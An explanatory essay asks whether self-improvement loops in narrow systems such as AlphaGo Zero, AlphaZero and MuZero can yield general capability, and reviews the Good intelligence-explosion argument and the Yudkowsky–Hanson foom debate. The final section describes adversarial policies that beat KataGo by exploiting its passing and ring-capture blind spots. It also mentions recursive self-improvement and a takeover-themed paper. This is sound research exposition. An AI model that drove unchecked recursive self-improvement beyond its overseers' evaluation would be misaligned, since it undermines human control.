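# Whether self-improving narrow AI systems can become generally capable

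## What the question asks and how the cases are compared

Many AI systems learn from material they produce. A Go program plays against itself and learns from the results. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, attempts mathematics problems and trains on the attempts that came out right. A coding agent edits its own program and keeps the edits that raise its test score. Each of these is a self-improvement loop, a repeated process that scores or selects a system's own outputs and uses them to improve the system.

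Some of the systems are narrow, meaning that they can act, or people can score them, only within one task or a family of closely related tasks. General capability is competence across many kinds of task, including kinds the system never trained on. The question is whether a self-improvement loop that starts in a narrow system can ever lead to general capability, or only to a better specialist.

One of two conflicting intuitions is that a program that refines its own chess moves gets better only at chess, because it trains on nothing else. Salvaggio (2026) argues something similar about current language models in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Training has made them far stronger at code and mathematics, where software can check answers, but it does not follow that they have gained the other abilities they would need to drive their own improvement.

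The opposite intuition comes from how today's general systems were developed. Models that write software, prove theorems and hold conversations gained part of their ability by practicing on their own outputs. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), gives synthetic reinforcement learning (trial and error on artificially produced tasks) a major role in training language models. It also compares one promising loop to the board-game program AlphaZero. In this loop, the model uses extra computation to improve on its first answers, then trains until it gives the better answers straight away.

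The two intuitions are about systems with different starting points. The chess loop begins with little more than the rules of chess, whereas the language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing before its loop begins. The language model's success could mean that loops create broad ability, or only that they improve a broad range of abilities the model had already learned from that writing.

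### The parts of a training loop

Noughts and crosses is small enough to show the whole mechanism. The policy is the trained part of the system that chooses moves. In this game it can be a table with a row for each of the few thousand possible positions, and each row gives a probability for every empty square. Chess and Go have far too many positions for a table, so programmers use a neural network, which computes the probabilities using adjustable numbers called weights in place of the table's entries.

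A checker is an automatic procedure that determines whether an output is right. In this game it looks for three matching marks along any of eight lines. The result becomes a reward, a number such as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

The optimiser is the procedure that turns rewards into changes in the policy. For the opening move, each of the nine squares starts with a score of zero. The policy picks a square with probability proportional to e (about 2.718) raised to the power of that square's score, so every square starts with a chance of one in nine, or 11 per cent. If the program opens in the centre and wins, a very simple optimiser adds the reward to the centre's score, which becomes 1, and the chance of a centre opening rises to e/(e + 8), about 25 per cent. If the program loses instead, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. The optimiser treats later moves the same way,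 and over thousands of games good moves replace bad ones.

In self-play, the program's opponent is a copy or an earlier version of its own policy, so the opponent gets stronger as the policy improves. (For language models, self-play also includes one copy setting problems for another to solve.) But noughts and crosses is a draw under perfect play, so once both sides play perfectly, every reward is zero and the optimiser has no signal for improving the policy.

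The finished table is useless for chess, but a programmer can give the optimiser a blank policy and the rules of another game, and it will start again. AlphaZero's designers did something close to this with chess, shogi and Go. A general learning method can therefore produce many narrow systems, so we can infer little about the breadth of any policy from evidence that the method used to train it is general.

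The same parts appear in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the training behind the gains in code and mathematics that Salvaggio discusses. The policy is the language model, which chooses the next piece of text. The checker may be a set of software tests or a program that verifies proofs, and the optimiser makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to an accepted answer.

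Researchers may call a system self-improving even if it has outside help. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires that the loop run without continuing human correction and that each round build on the results of earlier ones. This definition allows outside checkers and even teacher models. A closed loop is stricter, because its only outside inputs are the rules, the checker or the starting model that people fixed at the beginning.

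Even a closed loop in this sense has an independent standard of success. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a system can generate plenty of candidates for itself, but that generation alone does not supply the criterion for whether a change is an improvement. The noughts-and-crosses program can play a million games without human help, but the eight winning lines still come from outside it. When the same family of models produces the training targets, the evidence and the verdicts, a model can become more consistent with itself without becoming more accurate.

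### Higher scores, transfer and open-endedness

Reports of self-improvement often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that the loop raises the system's score on a fixed task, as when a program loses fewer games of noughts and crosses than it did last week. The second is transfer, which is improvement on tasks that were not part of training. For example, a network trained only on noughts and crosses would show transfer if it learned Connect Four, a game of lining up four discs, faster than an untrained network does. The strongest claim is that the set of tasks the system has mastered keeps growing for as long as the loop runs. One case of transfer does not establish this, since the gain might be limited to one similar game.

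Researchers often discuss continuing growth under the name of open-endedness, and Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave the term a formal definition. A system produces a sequence of artefacts, which might be aircraft designs, theorems or successive versions of a policy. An observer watches the sequence and tries to predict what comes later. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artefact number T after seeing the first t of them, and E for the average over chance. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is some T′ beyond T such that

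E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, if the observer stops learning at any moment, something harder to predict always lies further ahead. The system is learnable if, for every T and all t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

That is, a longer look at the past always makes a given artefact easier to predict. An open-ended system satisfies both conditions.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate novelty and learnability with a television set. If the set shows uniform random noise, the observer gradually learns the statistics of the noise, and after that no later picture is harder to predict than an earlier one, so the process is learnable but not novel. If a remote control instead keeps switching the set to arbitrary new channels that are unrelated to one another, each switch can surprise the observer, but past channels don't help predict the next one, so the process is novel but not learnable.

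Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. A mouse might find a stream of aircraft designs novel but learn nothing from it, while an aerospace engineering student could find it novel and learn from it. The answer also depends on how long the observer watches. Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended only up to some time horizon, which is the most any real experiment could show.

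Open-endedness in this sense does not require generality. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, as open-ended for human observers because its successive policies kept surprising expert players, who could learn from them. Yet they call its intelligence narrow, and argue that self-play in a game is not enough to produce scientific or technical discoveries that draw on several distant fields. They class the language models of 2024 as general but not open-ended, arguing that a fixed body of training data must eventually run out of novelty for an observer able to model it. They concede that regular retraining on new data weakens this conclusion, and the growth of reinforcement learning since 2024 weakens it further.

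If we count policies for a single game as the artefacts, the system can meet both conditions while still being able to do only one task. For the ambitious claim about self-improvement to hold, the artefacts must be abilities on new kinds of task.

### What a loop can change

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers and complain that labels such as "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" hide large differences in ambition. They sort the work partly by what the system improves. To assess breadth, it helps to separate four things a system might change.

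The smallest thing a system can improve is a single answer. For example, a model drafts a solution, criticises it and revises it, or a game program looks a few moves ahead before choosing. The weights don't change, so the improvement is lost after that answer unless something stores it. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that language models without outside feedback largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Most newer systems base the criticism on something external, such as the result of running the code.

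A loop can also change the policy's weights, as in the noughts-and-crosses example, and then the gain lasts into the next game.

The supply of tasks can also change. A program might choose to practise positions it still misplays, or propose larger boards once the small one is too easy. This is the most direct way for a loop to widen what a system practises. But someone still has to define the range of possible tasks, and a program that only generates board sizes will never propose a question about chemistry.

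Last, a loop can change the improvement procedure itself, for example by rewriting the optimiser or the code that selects training games. If such changes make later rounds of improvement more effective, the process is recursive self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who distinguished getting better at improving from only getting better at tasks. Recursive self-improvement could occur in a single program that rewrites itself, but it could also occur in a larger system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a system of AI agents, human researchers and automatic evaluators in which each cycle's gains feed the next, and warns that a better component does not necessarily make the whole system better at research.

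The evaluator, meaning whatever decides whether one version is better than another, is the hardest part of the procedure to hand over to the system. Nearly all the work surveyed by Chen and colleagues improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, usually with people auditing the results. A system that also rewrites its own standard of "better" has no such fixed reference. Genewein and colleagues consider the lack of good evaluation one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement, because the feedback would have to improve as quickly as the system and cover general ability rather than one kind of test.

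### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The classic case for expecting recursive improvement to run very far comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected that people would build one such machine, probably from artificial neural circuitry, and that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes the central passage and fills in its reasoning, which runs as follows:

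1. People build an ultraintelligent machine, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *This step assumes that the machine is already general.*
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. The machine is therefore better than people at designing machines. Since people designed it, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself.
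4. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and to every machine after that.
5. If each machine does what it can, a series of ever more intelligent machines follows and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Chalmers divides the argument into three premises: there will be AI of at least human level; it will lead to AI beyond the most intelligent human; and that will lead to AI as far above us as we are above mice. The first premise introduces generality. One of his arguments for it is that people will eventually be able to emulate a human brain, and the emulation would have human breadth from the start. Good's steps do not explain how a chess program could become a machine with that breadth.

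The first step may not be necessary, because steps 3 and 4 require only skill at designing intelligent machines. A system that was superb at AI design and incompetent at everything else could start the sequence. It would be narrow by the definition above, though the systems it designed need not be. But each successor would have to be a better designer than the last, and breadth would increase only if something tested the new systems for it.

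Industry has taken up Good's idea. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) observes that recursive self-improvement was theoretical for more than half a century, but people now treat it as a real possibility, and at least one company, Recursive, is devoted entirely to it. The AI research agents central to this effort are mostly built around language models that already had broad abilities before any self-improvement loop began. Their progress is therefore evidence about steps 3 to 5, but much weaker evidence about whether a narrow system can reach step 1 by itself.

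### Four questions for each case

A self-improving system may improve an answer, its weights, its supply of tasks or its improvement procedure. The noughts and crosses system improves its table of move probabilities.

*What is held fixed, and by whom?* The programmer of the noughts-and-crosses loop chose the board, the rules, the form of the table and the optimiser, and the policy cannot change any of them. In broader systems, what people supplied is often harder to see, such as a starting model full of human knowledge or a designer's list of permitted tasks.

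*What supplies the learning signal?* Chen and colleagues rank the possible sources from formal verifiers, the strongest, to a model's assessment of itself, the weakest. They observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the source is stronger. The rules of a game are among the strongest sources, but they apply only to that game, so a system trained on a flawless signal can still be very narrow.

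The question is where the gains from self-improvement stop and whether they transfer to other tasks. A higher score on the tasks that guided the loop cannot settle this. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a checklist for studies of self-improvement, asks whether the headline result comes from the same tasks or signal used to select the changes. It also asks for a comparison system with an equal computing budget, a control such as shuffled feedback, and the number of times the researchers ran the whole loop from scratch. The budget comparison matters because a model can also score higher without improving, by making more attempts and keeping the best one.

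## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: learning a game from its rules alone

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. Computers played it badly for decades because there are too many possible games to search and, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts, nobody found good rules of thumb for judging a position. DeepMind's AlphaGo got around this by first imitating the moves of human experts and then improving by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

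AlphaGo Zero, the next version, had no human games to imitate. It began with random moves and learned in a closed loop, using only games against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) presented it as progress towards algorithms that reach superhuman level without human input, for problems where expert knowledge is expensive or doesn't exist.

### How the program learns

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a single neural network with two outputs. Given a position s, it produces p, a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v, a number between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end for the player about to move, where +1 means a certain win. The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

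The program does not play directly from p. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations in 1,600 short simulations. Every simulation starts at the current position and works down the tree of future moves. At each step it takes the move a with the highest value of Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where

U(s, a) = c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move, N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and the sum adds up the visits to every move b available in that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. Q(s, a) is the average of the v estimates for the positions that simulations have reached through that move. Q is therefore high for moves that have led to positions with high estimates, while U is high for moves to which the network gave a high probability but which the search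 has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program includes the result in the averages for all the moves that led there.

A position with two legal moves, A and B, can show the effect. Suppose the network gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. Suppose it also estimates v as 0 for every position after A and 0.6 for every position after B, both from the point of view of the player choosing. Let c be 1, let Q be 0 for an unvisited move, and let the opening tie go to A.

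| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move tried | Total visits (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | A | 2, 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.42 | B | 2, 1 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.86 | B | 2, 2 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.71 | B | 2, 8 |

Simulations 5 to 9 also go to B. By the tenth, A has gone so long without a visit that its score has almost caught up, and the eleventh simulation would return to it. In a real search, the averages also change as the simulations go deeper, and a promising move can lose its lead once the search finds the opponent's best reply.

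The search then converts the visit counts into new move probabilities, π, with each move's probability proportional to N(s, a) raised to the power 1/τ. With τ = 1, ten simulations give A a probability of 0.2 and B 0.8, whereas the network had given A 0.7 and B 0.3. In self-play, the program keeps τ at 1 for the first 30 moves of each game and samples its moves from π, so the games vary. After that, it lowers τ almost to zero, so it always plays the most visited move.

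When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. The program labels every position in the game with z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost. It then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + λ‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If v was 0.1 and the player won, it is 0.81. The second term measures how far the network's probabilities are from those of the search. In the two-move example it equals −(0.2 log 0.7 + 0.8 log 0.3), or about 1.03. It would fall to its minimum of about 0.50 if the network output 0.2 and 0.8. The last term keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

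The updated network guides the next round of searches. In AlphaGo Zero, each updated network first played 400 games against the current best network, and it was used to generate training games only if it won more than 55 per cent.

### Why the loop climbs, and where it stops

The loop works because the search plays better than the network that guides it. The network evaluates a position in a single pass, whereas the search combines the network's evaluations of hundreds of later positions and uses exact results wherever a simulation reaches the end of a game. Training gives the network some of that advantage. The improved network then guides the search deeper into the important lines of play, so the search again plays better than the network and produces new training targets.

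Silver and colleagues measured the gap on the Elo scale, a chess rating system in which a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75 per cent of games. Their strongest AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, when the bare network played whichever move it gave the highest probability. Taken literally, that difference means the bare network would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. Yet it was nearly as strong as the complete AlphaGo program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, so training had built a great deal of lookahead into the network's weights.

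Within days of AlphaGo Zero's publication, the AI safety researcher Christiano (2017) described the loop more generally in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. Christiano calls the search an amplifier because it runs a weak policy many times to reach a better decision than the policy could reach in one step. Training then teaches the policy to make that better decision directly, and the search uses the improved policy to reach still better decisions. To extend the loop beyond Go, Christiano imagines replacing the network with a question-answering system, and the search with a procedure that breaks a hard question into pieces and has the system answer each one. Christiano was interested in this approach for its safety, since a system that improves by thinking for longer might keep the aims it started with, while one that maximises a badly chosen reward might not.

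Christiano also observes that the process converges on a fixed point, where amplifying the policy no longer changes its decisions. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) describes a similar loop reaching such a point. Jones used AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, to train about 200 networks on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, small enough for an existing program to play perfectly. Strength rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computation, then levelled off at perfect play. Reaching perfect play on the largest board took a little under three hours on one graphics card. Jones had wondered whether strength would jump suddenly, as if a network had hit on a key insight, but found no such jumps.

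The ceiling is harder to place for Go because nobody knows what perfect play looks like. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) notes that the published training curves of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero also have long, nearly flat tails, but treats these as a possible sign that the networks were too small for the computation used to train them. A larger network might have kept improving, but only at Go.

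### What the loop needs from outside

AlphaGo Zero's first training run produced 4.9 million games. If they averaged 200 moves, the program ran more than a trillion simulations, and each one relied on a copy of the rules to determine which moves were legal and how the board looked after each move. That copy has to be fast and exact. If it allowed an illegal capture, the search would find it and training would teach the network to aim for it.

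The result of a game also has to be clear. Even two random players produce a winner, so the program could learn from its first game. Because the rules determine the outcome, if the network wrongly rates a position as winning, it will eventually lose games that correct the error. Human scoring was not clear enough for this. People stop a game of Go when they agree on who owns what, and their scoring methods fail if play ends before the boundaries are settled. Silver and colleagues therefore trained the program with Tromp–Taylor scoring, a version of the rules that assigns a result to any final position.

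"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" lists everything specific to Go that was built into AlphaGo Zero and would have to be replaced for the program to learn another game. The list includes the rules, the scoring, a network shaped to a 19-by-19 grid, and the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or reflected. Self-play training changed only the network's weights. The list doesn't include the optimiser or the form of the search, which the designers chose, or the search settings, which an automatic procedure tuned.

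These requirements limit how far Christiano's analogy can go. OpenAI's *Amplifying AI training* notes that AlphaGo Zero strengthens an existing training signal, whereas his proposal, iterated amplification, has to build one up, starting from small tasks that people can demonstrate. A program that splits hard questions into easier ones has no equivalent of a game's final score to show when the combined answer is wrong. DeepMind later found an equivalent in one area outside games, mathematical proof, where software can check every step.

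### The results

Within its limits, the loop was very effective. After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the original match. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four of Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which are chips designed for neural networks, while the older program used 48 TPUs spread over many machines.

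Silver and colleagues then trained a second, larger network for about 40 days and 29 million games, and held a tournament with a limit of five seconds per move.

| Player | Used human games in training | Hardware in the tournament | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 |
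| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | not stated | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero's most informative opponent was AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm and network design but started from human games and had handcrafted features. Master had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 of their 100 games. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a network of the same design only to predict human players' moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did and was the stronger player at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day. Because that network had no self-play, the experiment compares self-play with imitation. It doesn't show how much starting from human games would help or hurt a program that then trains by self-play.

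In December 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero that also plays other games and leaves out the parts that suited only Go. AlphaZero does not use rotations and reflections, which would be wrong in chess because pawns move only forward. It allows for draws, and it updates one network continually instead of requiring each new version to win a contest. It uses the same settings for chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), except that it scales the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves.

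AlphaZero generated its training games on 5,000 TPUs and trained its networks on another 64. Chess took nine hours and 44 million games, and shogi took 12 hours and 24 million. The Go run lasted 34 hours in the first account and 13 days in the fuller evaluation a year later. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) summarises that evaluation, which included a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won 91.2 per cent of its games against the shogi champion program Elmo and 61 per cent against AlphaGo Zero. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second and AlphaZero about 60,000.

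### One method, three networks

*Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a system can be both general and strong. This is true of the algorithm but not of the networks it produced. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights, so nothing that one network learned about Go helped another learn chess.

AlphaZero's networks for Go, chess and shogi could not process each other's positions, because their input formats differ. A Go position is encoded as 17 grids of numbers, a chess position as 119 and a shogi position as 362. The outputs differ too. The chess network assigns probabilities to 4,672 possible moves, the shogi network to 11,259 and the Go network to 362, one for each point on the board and one for passing. People wrote these formats and the rules for each game. For AlphaZero to play a fourth game, someone would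 have to write both again and train another network, which would play only that game.

AlphaZero would never add a fourth game by itself, because its training loop has no step that searches for new games, and finding one would not raise its score.

Jones's results with Hex also show a general method producing narrow networks. Jones used experiments on small boards to predict accurately how much computation a larger board would need. The researcher's knowledge of the method carried over from one board size to the next, but each network still learned its own board from nothing.

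In 2018, Silver and colleagues suggested that AlphaZero might be able to learn any game in which both players see the whole position, and called that an important step. They also wrote that AI systems often fail when a task changes even slightly, and that this remained a major challenge.

### MuZero: learning the rules as well

People supplied AlphaZero with the rules of each game, but these turned out to be partly replaceable. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero, which searches with a learned model instead of a copy of the rules. They wanted a method that could work in robotics and industry, where problems rarely come with a perfect simulator.

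MuZero has three learned functions in place of AlphaZero's one network. The first turns what the program observes, such as a Go board or a video-game screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and outputs a new hidden state and a predicted immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and outputs the policy p and the value v. The search runs entirely on hidden states. MuZero is trained only to predict reward, policy and value accurately, so its hidden states don't have to match the real board or screen.

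MuZero matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi. On a standard set of 57 Atari video games, its median score was about 20 times that of a human tester, and it beat the previous best system in 42 of the games. However, additional search helped much less in Atari than in Go, and Atari performance stopped improving at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attribute this to inaccuracies in the learned model, which would make the search less useful for training the network.

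MuZero's designers have to specify less, but the program still needs an external game that responds correctly to its moves and returns the score. It also needs extensive play, and the main Atari experiment used 20 billion frames. Its training signal still concerns only the game it is playing.

### The argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson

When AlphaGo Zero appeared, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had been debating since 2008 whether a single AI system could improve so quickly that it would leave the rest of the world behind, an event they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchanges. Yudkowsky thought that a few insights into the design of minds could produce such a jump. Hanson expected progress to come from accumulated knowledge and a great many specialised components, developed by many firms that trade with one another.

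Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and on Hanson's view such knowledge should be hard to replace. AlphaGo Zero played better without any of it. Yudkowsky had said in the debate that "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap," and he thought the result supported this. He also noted that the program was simpler than its predecessors and that one laboratory had built it without a market full of suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never beating a professional to far surpassing all of them, without any AI redesigning itself.

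Yudkowsky did not think AlphaGo Zero was general. He argued that if broad AI has to arrive slowly, one field at a time and with contributions from a whole economy, then progress in a single field should not look like AlphaGo Zero's. He anticipated the reply that Go is a closed world in which a program can create its own experience, while the real world may contain facts that take much longer to learn. In that case, he wrote, Hanson's side would have to assume that an AI could not quickly absorb what people had already found out.

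Hanson answered that the debate had always been about whether one system could outgrow everyone else across a range of work as broad as the world economy, not about single tasks. Computer science has produced many simple tools that achieve superhuman results on particular problems, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and Hanson considered AlphaGo Zero a fine addition to them. But most real problems require combinations of tools so complicated that managing them becomes the main difficulty, so one more tool is little evidence about whether a handful will ever be enough. Hanson had made a related point about innovation in general in *How Different AGI Software*, an earlier post prompted by AlphaGo, arguing that most of its value comes from many small advances and very little from rare large ones.

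The evidence from 2017 supports Hanson's argument about breadth more than Yudkowsky's. AlphaGo Zero could do without human knowledge because Go has a perfect simulator and an indisputable result, which served as substitutes. Most economic activity has neither. The evidence is more favorable to Yudkowsky's observations about design, since two simple changes brought big gains. Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network layer improved the program by more than 600 Elo points, and that merging its two networks into one added around 600 more.

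The size of the jump is disputed. In a later discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said Yudkowsky was overestimating it, and asked whether the arrival of neural networks would show up as a noticeable step on a graph of chess engines' strength over time. Far less effort had gone into Go than into chess, so the fast progress in Go may have been partly due to earlier neglect.

### What language models did to both positions

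Hanson said that the complexity of broadly capable systems, once they exist, would settle the matter. In 2017 the human brain was arguably the only such system. Language models are now examples too, and they don't fit either man's expectations very well.

Language models owe much of their breadth to the human writing they learned from before any practice on checkable problems. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was trained in the same order, first by imitation and then by reinforcement. Language models' reliance on human writing counts heavily against the idea that AlphaGo Zero showed accumulated human knowledge to be dispensable.

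But the models acquired that knowledge from ordinary writing, contrary to what Hanson had expected. He had spoken well of Cyc, a project whose staff typed facts about the world into a database by hand, and had thought that programs able to use such a database would arrive well before programs able to use ordinary writing. Yudkowsky's suggestion that an AI with the right design might quickly absorb what people know looks right in this respect, even though his own example was a program that absorbed none of it.

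*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate, checks the two men's predictions one by one. It scores the dispute over Cyc for Yudkowsky. It credits Hanson with predicting that AI designs would converge on a standard, so that an improvement made in one place would soon spread to others. It also favors Hanson on computing power, because Yudkowsky had estimated that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind of roughly human ability, and later progress depended on vastly larger machines. Better algorithms mattered too. According to *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), the open-source program KataGo had cut the computation needed to train a strong Go player from scratch about 40-fold by 2020. The review puts Hanson slightly ahead overall but acknowledges that much depends on how one reads 700 pages of loosely worded argument. Several of its readers scored the debate the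 other way.

The result of Hanson's own test depends on what one counts. A language model has a simple design, consisting largely of one type of layer, the transformer block, repeated many times and trained to predict text. Hanson's 2017 reply concerned the complexity that engineers have to build and manage, and by that measure broad ability needed far fewer parts than he expected. One could object that companies now surround their models with search tools, code runners and checkers. Readers of the 2023 review were also already arguing over whether GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, owed its gains to one or two ideas or to a hundred small ones. Still, the underlying model uses the same components for law, chemistry and poetry.

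The system is enormously complex if one counts what it has learned, and most of that complexity came from people. AlphaGo Zero's weights also held a great deal that nobody had programmed, but it learned this from a game with one board and one set of rules.

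## KataGo's defeats and what a superhuman game player understands

Go programs that learn by self-play beat every human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether this skill reflects an understanding of the game. They trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The second program won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, but played so badly that a novice on the research team could beat it.

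### A weak program that beats a strong one

KataGo learns much as AlphaZero does, with refinements that reduce the computation needed for training. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had played about 57 million games against itself, and its training had taken the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on a single V100 graphics processor. Its strength also depends on how many positions its search visits before each move. They estimate that it plays at a superhuman level with more than 128 visits, and they gave it 4,096 or more in their main tests.

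The researchers call the attacking program the adversary. Like any other player, it could only place stones and pass. During training it could feed positions to KataGo's network and read the outputs, but it had no access to the weights, and KataGo did not change. The researchers made two changes to AlphaZero's method. The adversary played all its training games against KataGo and learned only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to play like KataGo. In its tree search, it predicted the opponent's replies with KataGo's network instead of its own.

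A network with random weights loses to KataGo every time and learns little from the losses. The researchers therefore started training the adversary against an early version of KataGo that used no search. Whenever the adversary was winning often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version. Once it reached the strongest version, they gave that version more and more search, up to 131,072 visits a move.

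This training first found a weakness in how KataGo ends games. A game of Go is over when both players pass. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, stones that human players would agree are dead stay on the board and prevent the territory around them from counting. The adversary left a few such stones in KataGo's area. KataGo then passed with an estimated chance of winning above 99.5 per cent, and the adversary passed too and won on points. This adversary took only 20 GPU-days to train, but it failed once KataGo searched just 32 positions a move. The researchers fixed the weakness by forbidding KataGo to pass while the result could still change, then trained a new adversary against the patched program.

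The new adversary found a weakness in how KataGo judges rings of stones. In Go, a player captures a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary first builds a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it. In one game that the team analysed, the adversary began this encirclement at about move 74, and KataGo could still have saved the ring just before move 189. Someone who had played for a few months might have found the saving moves. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often until one move before the capture.

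| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo, but the time it takes soon becomes impractical. Ten million visits take over an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues took five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, went back to the last position in each where it could still have won, and had it search again with a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

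The adversary's training used 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's, and a version trained with 7.6 per cent as much won 94 per cent of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The adversary was still poor at Go in general. Over more than 2,300 games on a public server, its rank settled around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the beginner, and the beginner beats the adversary. An Elo rating puts all players on a single scale, so it cannot represent this cycle, and KataGo's very high rating did not reveal the weakness.

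### The same plan against other programs

Wang and colleagues then tested their adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1 per cent of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program, and the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves.

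People can carry out the plan too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on the KGS server, a version of KataGo that somebody else had set up. Pelrine even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would win practically every game against any opponent. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy.

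A match in July 2026 gives a sense of how large that advantage is. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost badly to KataGo in the first game and then won the next two. Shin had a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). He had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. He won the second game by conventional means, choosing an opening that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. So the best human player needs help to beat KataGo at ordinary Go, even though a much weaker player who knows about rings can give it nine stones and still win.

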